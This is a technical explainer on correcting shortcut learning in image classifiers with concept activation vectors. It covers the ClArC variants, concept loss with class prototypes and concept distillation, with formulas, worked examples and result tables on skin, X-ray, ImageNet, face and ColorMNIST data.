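A network with many classes has many logits. RR-ClArC gives each class *i* a weight *mᵢ* and penalises the weighted sum of their sensitivities *sᵢ*:

penalty = (Σᵢ *mᵢsᵢ*)²

To correct only one class, the engineer sets its weight to 1 and all the others to 0.

To correct every class, one could set all the weights to 1, but then opposite effects cancel. If the artefact has a sensitivity of 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for another, the sum is zero and the network pays no penalty. Dreyer and colleagues therefore choose each weight at random, +1 or −1, for every image. With two classes, the signs match half the time and the penalty is 0. The other half of the time the sum is 1 or −1 and the penalty is 1. The average is 0.5, which equals 0.5² + (−0.5)². In general, the products of different classes' sensitivities average out to zero, which leaves

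average penalty = Σᵢ *sᵢ*²

Random signs therefore penalise every class's sensitivity with only one gradient per image. They improved the results only slightly over setting all the weights to 1.

### Results on skin, bones, objects and faces

Dreyer and colleagues tested the three ClArC methods on four tasks. They added the artefacts for three of the tasks, and the fourth used a link between collars and hair colour that was already present in CelebA.

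| Dataset | Task | Artefact | Where it appears in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | Classify 25,331 images of skin lesions into 8 types | Hidden message in the pixel values | 8 to 12.5% of melanomas |
| Bone Age | Sort 12,611 X-rays of children's hands into 5 age ranges | Increased brightness | 20% of one age range |
| ImageNet | Recognise 1,000 kinds of object in 1.3 million photographs | Timestamp | 50% of photographs of tench, a fish |
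| CelebA | Recognise blond hair in about 33,500 portraits | Collar | 6% of blond people |

To make the networks more sensitive to the timestamp, the researchers also added it to 0.1% of images from all ImageNet classes and relabelled those images "tench".

They trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 on each task, computed pattern CAVs in the last convolutional layer, and fine-tuned every network for ten epochs (passes through the data). They fine-tuned even the uncorrected networks and those that then received P-ClArC, so extra training alone can't explain the differences. They also tested Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), an older method that penalises the output's gradient with respect to pixels inside a mask. They chose the penalty strengths on validation images.

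Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent on clean test images, then on biased ones. The biased images all contained the artefact in the first three datasets, and were portraits with collars in CelebA.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Bone Age, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
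| Bone Age, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| ISIC, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ISIC, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
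| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 95.5 / 74.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 75.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |
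| Average | 80.9 / 53.7 | 80.3 / 60.8 | 69.5 / 56.7 | 79.2 / 64.7 | 79.1 / 72.4 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on biased images in all twelve rows, tying with P-ClArC in one. On average, it recovered about 19 of the 27 points that the uncorrected networks lost when the artefact was present. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points on average, but by more in some cases, such as 5.5 points for EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions. A-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount but recovered much less accuracy on biased images. P-ClArC's results varied widely, matching RR-ClArC on bone age with VGG-16 but reducing EfficientNet-B0 to 19.7% accuracy on clean skin images.

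How RR-ClArC compares with RRR, which uses pixel masks, depends on the kind of artefact. A change in brightness or a hidden message covers the whole image, so the mask must too, and RRR penalises reliance on the lesion or the bone along with the artefact. On Bone Age, RRR raised the average biased accuracy only from 46.8% to 49.1%, while RR-ClArC reached 74.1%. For collars, which occupy a small region, RRR came within two points of RR-ClArC for every network, a gap smaller than the sampling error. But the researchers derived the CelebA masks from heatmaps of the CAV rather than drawing them by hand, so RRR also benefited from the concept images in this test.

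RR-ClArC also brought most TCAV scores close to the neutral 0.5. On ISIC, for example, VGG-16's score fell from 0.84 to 0.49. ResNet-18's score on the same images fell only from 1.00 to 0.76, even though the average size of its sensitivity dropped by almost 99%. This is because TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities, and the tiny ones that remained were still mostly positive. With P-ClArC, some scores stayed at 1.00, probably because the researchers measured sensitivity after the projection. P-ClArC changes what the later layers receive but doesn't retrain them, so they remain as sensitive to the CAV direction as before.

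For timestamps and collars, Dreyer and colleagues also measured relevance, the share of a heatmap's total weight that falls on the artefact. In VGG-16, RR-ClArC lowered the timestamp's share from 19.6% to 8.7% and the collar's from 13.6% to 2.3%. RRR had the lowest share, or tied for it, in all six comparisons, as expected, since it acts directly on the artefact's pixels. In EfficientNet-B0, RR-ClArC reduced the sensitivity to the collar CAV almost to zero but lowered the collar's share of relevance only from 26.1% to 21.3%, probably because the network also represented collars in ways that a single direction didn't capture.

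RR-ClArC lengthened VGG-16's training by about 20% on average, compared with 73% for RRR. For EfficientNet-B0 on skin images, RR-ClArC took only 2.5% longer than ordinary training, while RRR took 13 times as long. Finding the right λ takes work, because a value that suits one network can be useless for another. The best value on Bone Age was 10⁸ for VGG-16 and 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0. As λ increases, biased accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, and with very large values every further epoch makes the network worse. Changing the form of the penalty, for example by using the cosine of the angle between gradient and CAV, made no significant difference.

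The conditions in these experiments were favourable because the artefact mostly affected one class, which had plenty of images with and without it for computing the CAV. In Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison on small, skewed datasets, neither P-ClArC nor RR-ClArC was the most consistent method.

### How the choice of vector changes the correction

With a filter CAV, the penalty can be zero while the model is still biased. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the true concept shift was (1, 0) and the best separator was (1, −0.8). A logit with gradient (0.8, 1) has a sensitivity of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 along the separator, so RR-ClArC would not penalize it, even though adding the concept to an image still raises the logit by 0.8.

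In the 2025 revision of their paper, Pahde and colleagues measured the effect in real networks by applying RR-ClArC with pattern CAVs and with filter CAVs from SVMs and from lasso, logistic and ridge regression. One set of networks was trained on skin images with a timestamp on 1% of the melanomas, and the other on hand X-rays with increased brightness in 20% of one age range. The figures are accuracies on test images that all contain the artefact.

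| Network and images | Uncorrected | Four filter CAVs | Pattern CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, skin | 28% | 30–37% | 69% |
| VGG-16, hands | 50% | 55–70% | 75% |
| ResNet-18, skin | 54% | 54–60% | 73% |
| ResNet-18, hands | 48% | 67–74% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin | 55% | 54–55% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, hands | 46% | 47–50% | 61% |

The pattern CAV worked better in five of the six cases, and for VGG-16 on skin images the correction worked only with the pattern CAV. Pahde and colleagues suggest that in the exception, ResNet-18 on hands, other useful signals may correlate with the artefact's direction. The pattern CAV also sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images more than the filter CAVs did. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean skin images fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern CAV, but stayed between 82% and 84% with the filter CAVs. Correcting with a vector that captures little of the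 artefact also has little effect on clean accuracy.

The pattern CAV's advantage was much smaller for artefacts that occur naturally in the skin collection. The researchers corrected separate networks for sticking plasters, rulers and pen marks, and made biased test images by automatically cutting these objects out of some photographs and pasting them into others. With plasters, VGG-16's accuracy was 75% before correction, 76 to 78% with filter CAVs and 79% with the pattern CAV. ResNet-18 stayed at 79% with every vector, and the pattern CAV lowered EfficientNet-B0 from 82% to 79%. This was a weak test, because plasters had little effect on these two networks before correction and the automatic cutting makes errors. It is also the test closest to practice, but the large gains came from artefacts that researchers inserted.

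### When the unwanted concept overlaps a useful one

These corrections fail mainly by suppressing a useful concept along with the unwanted one. Suppose the artefact's direction is (1, 0) and the network represents pale skin, which matters for diagnosis, along (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine similarity between them is 0.6. The projection removes the first value, leaving (0, 0.8) of the pale-skin vector. If a class score has weights (0.6, 0.8), each unit of pale skin raises it by 1 before the projection and by 0.64 after. If the cosine similarity were 1, the projection would remove the whole pale-skin vector.

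RR-ClArC has the same conflict, because a model whose gradient is at right angles to the CAV can't use the shared part either. But fine-tuning can compensate by increasing the weight on the part that remains, which P-ClArC can't do on its own. This may be why RR-ClArC usually loses less clean accuracy. Dreyer and colleagues attribute the expected loss to overlap, but add that accuracy could also rise if the network learns a better strategy.

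In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested whether clean images all have the same position along the CAV, as P-ClArC assumes. They computed a CAV for bright reflections in skin images, using pairs of images that differed only in the reflection. Clean images varied considerably along this vector, and those with pale skin or white patches were far along it. The vectors for reflections, plasters and pen marks also overlapped with the average directions of several diagnoses.

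The same happened with computer-generated birds. The researchers added a green box to a third of the training images of one species and labelled those images as a second species. In ResNet-18, clean images of the second species also scored highly on the CAV for the box. P-ClArC therefore pushed them towards the first species, and accuracy on clean images fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. The damage can grow with the number of artefacts, because each new CAV removes another direction. When P-ClArC suppressed ten artefacts at once in a version with ten species, VGG-16's accuracy on clean images fell from 91.8% to 4.6%.

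The correction can be limited to the classes that need it. A timestamp is irrelevant to whether a photograph shows a tench, but similar features help a model recognise a digital clock. Dreyer and colleagues selected the 20 ImageNet classes whose logits rose most when they added a timestamp, including "web site", "scoreboard" and "digital clock". In VGG-16, P-ClArC and A-ClArC clearly reduced accuracy on these classes. RR-ClArC also reduced it when correcting every class, but not when correcting only "tench". In ResNet-18, P-ClArC instead improved accuracy on the 20 classes, which the researchers attribute to the projection adding some of the timestamp direction to images that had little of it.

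Bareeva and colleagues take a similar approach without retraining. Their reactive version of P-ClArC runs the network normally, then projects only if a condition holds. The condition can be that the network predicted a class linked to the artefact, that a separate classifier detected the artefact, or both. They tested it on images of skin lesions, suppressing reflections, plasters and pen marks. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on clean images, then on images with an added reflection.

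| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC on every image | If a linked class is predicted | If the artefact is also detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
| VGG-16 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Both conditions restored most of the clean accuracy. Also requiring the detector to find a reflection made the correction much weaker, especially for VGG-16, because the detector missed many reflections. Checking only the predicted class was the better compromise, although it lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images by almost seven points.

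Limiting the correction to particular classes helps when different classes need the overlapping concepts, but not when a single class needs one concept and should ignore the other. For example, a model should recognise a ColorMNIST zero by its shape and ignore its colour. Penalising one logit also doesn't stop the concept from affecting the others. A timestamp may no longer raise the logit for "tench", but it can still raise the one for "digital clock" and cause the model to classify a photograph of a fish as a clock. Engineers should therefore check whether the model now assigns images of the corrected class to other classes.

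### Using CAVs to decide which layers to retrain

A CAV can guide a correction without being part of the loss function. A Mayo Clinic study, *Efficient adversarial debiasing with concept activation vector* (2024), used CAVs to find the convolutional layers in which medical image networks learn to recognise patients' race. The researchers then used adversarial training to retrain the networks only up to those layers, which limited the drop in accuracy on the medical task. In adversarial training, a second network typically learns to predict race from the first network's activations, while the first learns to make those predictions fail.

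This reverses the ClArC procedure, which freezes the layers up to the CAV and trains the ones after it. The early layers can change here because the CAV is used only to choose where to intervene. Once they change, the old CAV doesn't describe the network, but it is no longer needed for training.

The researchers tested the networks on images from outside the training collection and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For chest X-rays, the average AUC was 0.57 for the original networks, barely better than guessing, and 0.87 for those corrected by adversarial training, which used no external data. Standard fine-tuning with external data reached 0.81. For mammograms, correction raised the average AUC from 0.80 to 0.86 in networks trained on white, Black and Asian patients and tested on a mainly Hispanic population.

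These large gains show that the networks work better on new populations, but average AUC can rise without the gap between racial groups narrowing. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing layers with CAVs and how much from adversarial training itself. Separating the two would require a comparison with adversarial training of the whole network.

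## Fine-tuning with a concept loss and class prototypes

RR-ClArC penalises the squared response of a logit to the CAV and freezes the early layers. Gupta and colleagues instead penalise an angle and train the early layers. Their full method also replaces the classifier's output with the distance between an image's activation and the typical activations of its class. This changes which layers the penalty trains and what it removes.

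### The concept loss

Let *g* be the gradient of the ordinary classification loss with respect to an image's activation at the chosen layer, and *v* the CAV. The concept loss is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

*L*_C = |cos(*g*, *v*)| = |*g* · *v*| / (‖*g*‖ ‖*v*‖)

It is 0 when the gradient is at right angles to the CAV, so that a small step along the CAV leaves the classification loss unchanged. It is 1 when the two lie along the same line. Fine-tuning minimises

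*L* = *L*_class + λ*L*_C

for a few passes through the data.

The absolute value, like the squaring in RR-ClArC, is meant to avoid creating the opposite bias. When the gradient is of a loss instead of a logit, minimizing a plain cosine could even strengthen the original shortcut. In ColorMNIST, redness lowers the loss on a red zero, so the cosine starts out negative, and moving it towards −1 would make the network rely more on redness.

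To make a network more sensitive to a concept, engineers replace *L*_C with 1 − *L*_C, which is smallest when the gradient is parallel to the CAV. Because *L*_C uses an absolute value, the new loss is equally small when the gradient points the opposite way. A network meant to count stripes as evidence for "zebra" could in principle learn to count them as evidence against it, although the classification loss will usually prevent this if the training zebras have stripes. Gupta and colleagues warn that people could use this version to add a bias deliberately.

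The CAV comes from logistic regression, so it is a filter CAV. As with RR-ClArC, the loss can reach zero while some bias remains.

### Penalising an angle instead of a size

Suppose the CAV is (1, 0). The table compares the concept loss with a squared penalty for three gradients.

| Gradient | Absolute cosine | Squared response to the CAV |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 9 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.09 |
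| (3, 40) | 0.075 | 9 |

Making the whole gradient ten times smaller cuts the squared penalty a hundredfold, but the cosine stays at 0.6 because the concept still accounts for the same share of the network's response. However, a network can lower the cosine by responding more strongly to everything else. When the gradient's second entry grows from 4 to 40, the cosine falls to 0.075 while the response to the concept remains 3.

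The cosine is particularly useful with the gradient of the classification loss, which is tiny for images that the network classifies confidently. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss,

*g* = −(1 − *p*) ∇(*z*_correct − *z*_other)

where *p* is the probability that the network gives the correct label and the *z*'s are the two logits. A network with a strong shortcut is very confident on its training images. At *p* = 0.999, the factor 1 − *p* is 0.001, and squaring the response would shrink the penalty by a factor of a million. In the cosine, this factor cancels. What remains is the angle between the CAV and the gradient of the difference between the logits, and that difference decides which label wins. With more classes, the gradient combines the differences between the correct logit and each of its rivals, weighted by the rivals' probabilities.

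The choice also affects the best value of λ. Gupta and colleagues tried values across at least seven orders of magnitude, starting at 0.01, and found that values close to 20 worked best. The best values for RR-ClArC were mostly at least millions of times larger, because squaring a small response makes it much smaller. At λ = 20, a cosine of 0.6 adds 12 to the total loss. Guessing among ten digits gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so the concept loss dominates until the cosine falls to about 0.1.

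The cosine makes λ easier to set but may not improve the correction, since Dreyer and colleagues found no significant gain from using it in RR-ClArC.

Engineers shouldn't choose the weight of any concept penalty using images that contain the shortcut. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) demonstrates the problem with a related penalty. The researchers added markers to retinal photographs so that the markers matched the diagnosis, then tuned the penalty on validation images with the same markers. The tuned networks were hardly more robust, because the tuning favoured settings that let the networks exploit the markers. Settings carried over from a simpler dataset worked much better.

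### Building class prototypes

The classification loss compares the network's output with a label, but there are no labels for the output of an intermediate layer. Gupta and colleagues wanted to measure sensitivity inside the network, where they expected concepts to be more pronounced, so they replaced the label with a class prototype, a set of typical activations for the class.

The class prototypes come from K-means, a standard method for sorting points into *K* groups. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of *K* centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. *K* = 7 gave the best accuracy on ColorMNIST. Gupta (2023), in *Leveraging Human-Centered Explanations for Model Improvement and Evaluation*, adds that the team ran 200 images of each class through the network and stored only the centres.

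If *a* is an image's activation and *P*₁ to *P*_K are the centres for its class, the prototype loss is the average squared distance to them:

*L*_p = (1/*K*) Σₖ ‖*a* − *P*ₖ‖²

The gradient of *L*_p then takes the place of *g* in the concept loss. Fine-tuning goes like this:

1. Compute the CAV and the prototypes from the network before correction.
2. For each batch of images, compute the classification loss and the concept loss, using the prototype of each image's own class.
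3. Update the weights to lower the combined loss.
4. After every few batches, run K-means again and move each centre 30% of the way towards its new position.

The fourth step uses the rule

*P*_next = (1 − α)*P*_old + α*P*_new

with α = 0.3. A centre at 10 whose newly computed position is 20 therefore moves to 13. This lets the prototypes follow the changing activations without sudden jumps.

### What the prototype version penalises

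The gradient of the prototype loss is simple enough to work out by hand. The gradient of ‖*a* − *P*ₖ‖² is 2(*a* − *P*ₖ), and averaging over the centres gives

∇*L*_p = 2(*a* − *P̄*)

where *P̄* is the average of the centres. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the angle, so the concept loss becomes

*L*_C = |cos(*a* − *P̄*, *v*)|

Gupta and colleagues don't state this consequence. It is a deduction from their published formulas, and their released code could differ in detail. The deduction also assumes that the CAV and the prototypes belong to the same layer. Their equations and algorithm use a single layer, although elsewhere they describe measuring the effect of one intermediate layer on another. If the prototypes came from a later layer than the CAV, the gradient would also depend on the layers in between.

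With a single layer, the concept loss doesn't depend on the logit or any later layer, so it trains only the layers up to the chosen one. These are the same layers that RR-ClArC freezes. The ColorMNIST network has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and the CAV belongs to the second convolutional layer, so the concept loss changes only the convolutional layers. The fully connected layers learn only from the classification loss and adapt to the activations they receive, so they may remain sensitive to movement along the CAV.

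The loss also reduces variation in the concept within each class. Suppose the CAV is (1, 0), the average prototype for zeros is (5, 2), and one image of a zero has the activation (8, 6). Its deviation from the prototype is (3, 4), so its concept loss is 0.6. If training moves the activation to (5, 6), the deviation becomes (0, 4) and the loss falls to 0.

Now suppose the first value is 5 for every image of a zero and 0 for every image of a one. The concept loss is zero for all of these images, yet the first value still separates the two digits perfectly, because the loss does not directly penalise differences between class centres. This is a serious gap in ColorMNIST, where colour differs between digits and hardly varies within a digit.

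The loss can reduce those differences indirectly, because the same weights can create variation both within a class and between classes. If the first activation value is 0.05 times the number of red pixels, zeros with 80 to 120 red pixels have values from 4 to 6, while ones, which contain no red, have a value of 0. The network can remove the spread among the zeros by lowering the weight from 0.05 to 0, which also removes the difference between zeros and ones.

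Updating the prototypes helps in this example. If the average prototype stayed at 5, lowering the weight to 0 would leave every zero five units away from it, and the concept loss would penalize the change. With updates, the prototype follows the activations, falling from 5 to 3.5 after one update and to about 0.1 after ten.

The number of clusters has a limited effect because only the average of the cluster centres enters the gradient, but it can matter when the clusters vary in size. Suppose 190 images of young women lie at position 0 along an age CAV and 10 images of old women lie at position 10. Their mean position is 0.5, but if K-means puts the two age groups into separate clusters, the average of the centres is 5. The 10 rare images together then count as much as the 190 common ones, which may be useful in a biased collection. This effect can't explain why seven clusters worked best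 on ColorMNIST, where no digit has a rare colour.

The same derivation raises a doubt about using 1 − *L*_C with prototypes. That loss is smallest when images of a class differ from their prototype only along the CAV. Minimizing it would therefore make the concept vary more within the class, which does not necessarily make the classifier rely on the concept.

### How much the choice of gradient matters

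Gupta and colleagues compared four gradients in the concept loss on ColorMNIST, using CAVs from the larger teacher network. They measured accuracy on test digits with reversed colours.

| Gradient in the concept loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logit | 25.55% |
| Final classification loss | 30.94% |
| Prototype loss, prototypes fixed | 40.02% |
| Prototype loss, prototypes updated | 41.83% |

Switching from the final loss to fixed prototypes gave the largest gain, about nine points. Prototypes also helped without a teacher, raising accuracy from 9.96% to 26.97%. Elsewhere, the paper lists 50.93% for the teacher and prototypes together, but that figure matches its result with an additional pixel-level loss, so it overstates the contribution of prototypes.

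Updating the prototypes added only 1.81 points, while the researchers report a spread of 1.42 points over five training runs of the version with the additional loss. This is weak evidence that updating helps. Fixed prototypes did nearly as well, so the drift of the prototypes can't be the main reason the method works.

The five-point advantage of the final loss over the logit is plausible, since the final loss depends on how the scores for all the digits compare, while a single logit is the score for only one. But the four versions may need different values of λ, and the researchers report only one best value, close to 20. If they used it for all four, some of the differences could be due to that value suiting some versions better than others.

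The prototype version's success on ColorMNIST is harder to explain, because it doesn't directly penalise differences between digits. One possible explanation is the shared weights in the red-pixel example. Another is that any strong penalty on the early layers disrupts the features the network learned first, which gives it a chance to learn shape during fine-tuning. Accuracy still reached 23.6% when the CAV came from a teacher trained only on grey digits, which gives some support to the second explanation. But that vector wasn't random, because the coloured patches also differed from the white blobs in shape and brightness. A proper control would use random vectors with the same λ and prototypes to show how much of the gain depends on having found the colour direction.

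### Fixed and recomputed CAVs

Since the early layers change during fine-tuning, the CAV gradually goes out of date. Gupta and colleagues kept the initial CAV in their main experiments, but also tried recomputing it at regular intervals, such as every 100 or 200 training steps.

In one ColorMNIST run, the plotted concept loss fell from 105.98 at the start to 9.51 at step 199. It jumped to 20.61 when the researchers recomputed the CAV, then fell again. They saw the same pattern on their other datasets. Accuracy differed by less than 0.3 percentage points between fixed and recomputed CAVs, so they recommend keeping the CAV fixed, which is simpler.

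None of these loss values can be a single cosine, because a cosine can't exceed 1. Neither the paper nor Gupta's thesis explains the scale, but the published settings rule out the sum of the cosines over a batch of 32 images, which is at most 32, and the average cosine multiplied by λ, which is at most 20 when λ is 20. Multiplying the batch sum by 20 could give up to 640, and on that scale the average cosine would start at 0.17, fall to 0.015 and rise to 0.032.

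Other explanations would also fit, such as summing a separate cosine for each position in the layer or not dividing by the vectors' lengths. Without that division, part of the fall could come from shorter gradients, an effect the cosine is supposed to rule out.

If the scale stayed the same throughout the run, the relative changes in the loss are still informative. It fell by 91%, then more than doubled with the fresh CAV, but remained 81% below its starting value. The old CAV therefore made the correction look more complete than it was. The lower final loss with a fixed CAV isn't evidence of a better correction, because that loss measures only the relation to a vector that may no longer represent colour.

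### Whether the network moved the concept

Moving the concept could produce this pattern, as a small example shows. Suppose colour originally shifts an activation by (10, 0), and after some training shifts it by (1, 2). Along the old CAV, (1, 0), the shift has fallen from 10 to 1. Along a fresh CAV pointing in the direction (1, 2), the shift is about 2.2. The network has therefore lost about 78% of its colour signal rather than the apparent 90%, and most of what remains lies in a new direction.

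The jump in the loss is consistent with such a partial move, but it doesn't prove one. The previous 199 steps of fine-tuning reduced the loss for one exact vector, so a slightly different vector would probably give a higher loss even if the concept hadn't moved. Filter CAVs vary between fits. When the CAV comes from a teacher, the published algorithm also retrains the mapping between the two networks before each new CAV, which adds more variation. Computing several CAVs at step 199, without fine-tuning in between, would show how large a jump to expect from this variation alone.

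The accuracy figures suggest that any change in the direction encoding colour had little practical effect. If colour had moved to a new direction and still determined the predictions, penalising that direction should have improved accuracy on reversed colours. But the figures would be the same if colour moved again after every update. Accuracy was still far from perfect, so colour may still have been encoded in directions that neither the original CAV nor the recomputed ones captured.

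A concept can also bypass the penalised layer. For the BFFHQ faces, Gupta and colleagues used ResNet-18 and applied their method to the first convolution in its last block. In a ResNet, each block adds its input to the output of its convolutions, so information about age can reach the final layers without passing through the penalised activations. The concept loss doesn't prevent this, and a new CAV in the same layer wouldn't reveal it. The output of the whole block would be a safer choice, because everything the classifier uses passes through it.

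More recent evidence also favours fixed vectors, though for a somewhat different loss. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* pulls activations towards the directions of concepts that the network should use. The researchers trained ResNet-18 to detect squares in 300 images from the Elements dataset, where squares always came with diagonal stripes, and tested it on images without that link. Training often became unstable when they recomputed the vectors, and the best results came from computing them once at the start. They attribute the instability to each new vector changing the goal before the network has adapted to the last one. As a compromise, they suggest a moving average of the vectors, much like the gradual update of the prototypes.

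Their result applies only partly to unwanted concepts. When a loss pulls activations towards a fixed vector, the network can learn to represent the wanted concept there, so the vector stays relevant. But the network can satisfy a loss that pushes an unwanted concept away from a fixed vector by representing that concept elsewhere.

The benefits on real images were also modest. On retinal photographs from five outside collections, the average of the accuracies for healthy and diseased eyes rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. ResNet-152, a much deeper network, showed little improvement in tests of its reliance on the added markers. Filter CAVs gave the most reliable gains on the retinal task, whereas pattern CAVs usually worked better with RR-ClArC. The researchers suggest that filter CAVs give a stronger training signal because they are chosen to separate images, so it may be worth trying both types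 when early layers are free to change.

A fixed CAV is a reasonable default when training with Gupta and colleagues' method. Testing the corrected network requires new CAVs, computed from its own activations in the penalised layer and at least one later layer, because the original vector can't detect a concept that has moved.

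## Learning the concept from a larger teacher model

A network that needs correcting may be a poor source for the CAV, because it may represent the unwanted concept and the class in nearly the same direction. Concept distillation takes the CAV from a larger network, the teacher, whose training didn't associate the concept with the class. The network being corrected is the student.

Concept distillation takes its name from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce a large network's output probabilities. As Gupta explains, concept distillation transfers only the direction of a concept, and the student still learns its task from the labels in its own training set. A teacher with no outputs for digits can therefore help correct a digit classifier.

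### Why a biased network gives a poor vector

In the ColorMNIST training set, redness and shape each identify a zero perfectly, so the network doesn't have to represent them separately to classify zeros correctly. The network was also trained only on coloured digits, so its activations for flat red patches may mean little.

To check this, Gupta and colleagues used red patches and patches in other colours to compute three CAVs for "red", one in the teacher, one in the teacher's activations mapped into the student's activation space, and one in the biased student. They then measured the cosine similarity between each CAV and the same network's activations for four kinds of image.

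| Source of the CAV | Red patches | Red zeros | Other red digits | Zeros in other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.084 | −0.013 | −0.009 | 0.005 |
| Teacher, mapped | 0.287 | −0.044 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Biased student | −0.023 | −0.019 | −0.013 | 0.000 |

The order within each row matters more than the signs, because a linear classifier has its own threshold. Red patches rank first for the teacher, before and after mapping, but last for the student. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the student confuses red with red zeros, while the teacher has the intended concept.

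The numbers don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. The student's four values lie within 0.023 of each other, which suggests that its vector represents hardly anything, rather than "red zero". If the teacher's vector represented "red" in general, red zeros would score higher than zeros in other colours, but they score lower in all three rows. It clearly picks out flat red patches, but the table gives no evidence that it picks out redness in a digit, which is what the student has to ignore.

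### The distillation procedure

The teacher is DINO, a vision transformer trained on many unlabeled images. Gupta and colleagues used a version with 85 million parameters. It produces 768 numbers for each position in an image, which they reduced to 64 by keeping the directions along which they vary most. The students were much smaller: a four-layer network for digits and ResNet-18 for faces.

The teacher's and student's activations differ in size and meaning, so a vector from one can't be used directly in the other. A small autoencoder connects them. Its encoder *E* turns a teacher activation *a*_T into an estimate of the student's activation *a*_S for the same image, and its decoder *D* turns that estimate back into a teacher activation. The procedure has six steps:

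1. Run the concept and negative sets through both networks and record the activations. The student's come from its last convolutional layer.
2. Train the autoencoder on these pairs for at most five passes through the images, and keep the best encoder. The loss is ‖*E*(*a*_T) − *a*_S‖² + ‖*D*(*E*(*a*_T)) − *a*_T‖².
3. Leave all three networks unchanged and fit a logistic regression that separates the mapped activations *E*(*a*_T) of the concept set from those of the negative set. Its weight vector is the CAV.
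4. Keep the CAV only if its classifier is more than 70% accurate. If there are several concepts, average the concept losses for all the CAVs that pass.
5. Compute class prototypes from the student's activations, and fine-tune the student with the classification loss plus the concept loss.
6. Test the student alone. The finished classifier contains neither the teacher nor the autoencoder.

The accuracy filter replaced a stricter check. Gupta and colleagues first tested each concept against many random image sets, as TCAV does, but this took too long when they recomputed the CAVs during training. They report that the simple filter worked equally well.

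The extra steps need little computing power. On one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, training the autoencoder, fitting the CAVs and computing the prototypes took 15 to 30 seconds in total. The autoencoder has fewer than 120,000 parameters. The teacher processes only the concept and negative sets, usually 50 to 150 images, so its size hardly affects the total computation. Fine-tuning takes most of the time. On the same card, the digit networks converged in under two hours, within two or three passes through the data, and the face network took up to four hours.

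### What the mapping passes on

If the encoder were perfect, *E*(*a*_T) would equal *a*_S, and the CAV would be the same as one computed from the student's own activations. The method therefore depends on an imperfect mapping. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the mapping loss on ColorMNIST fell only from 11 to 5. They also tried much larger mapping networks, which reduced the mapping loss but gave less accurate students.

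A small example suggests why. Suppose the teacher has a single activation value, 1 for red patches and 0 for others. The student's values are 5 and 7 for two red patches, and 1 and 3 for two others. The best mapping sends every red patch to 6 and every other patch to 2. This removes the variation within each set but keeps the difference between the means at 4.

The same holds for any linear least-squares mapping from teacher activations that predict the concept label exactly. The mapping's errors average to zero within each set, so the difference between the sets' means doesn't change. With a pattern CAV, this idealised mapping would therefore return the student's own vector.

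Gupta and colleagues use a filter CAV, which depends on the variation within the sets. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding the concept shifted the activation by (1, 0), but lighting noise tilted the best separating direction to (1, −0.8). If the teacher's activations encoded colour but not lighting, the mapping would send every example in a set to that set's mean. The direction that best separates two points is the one from one point to the other, so the filter CAV would be (1, 0), the same as the student's pattern CAV.

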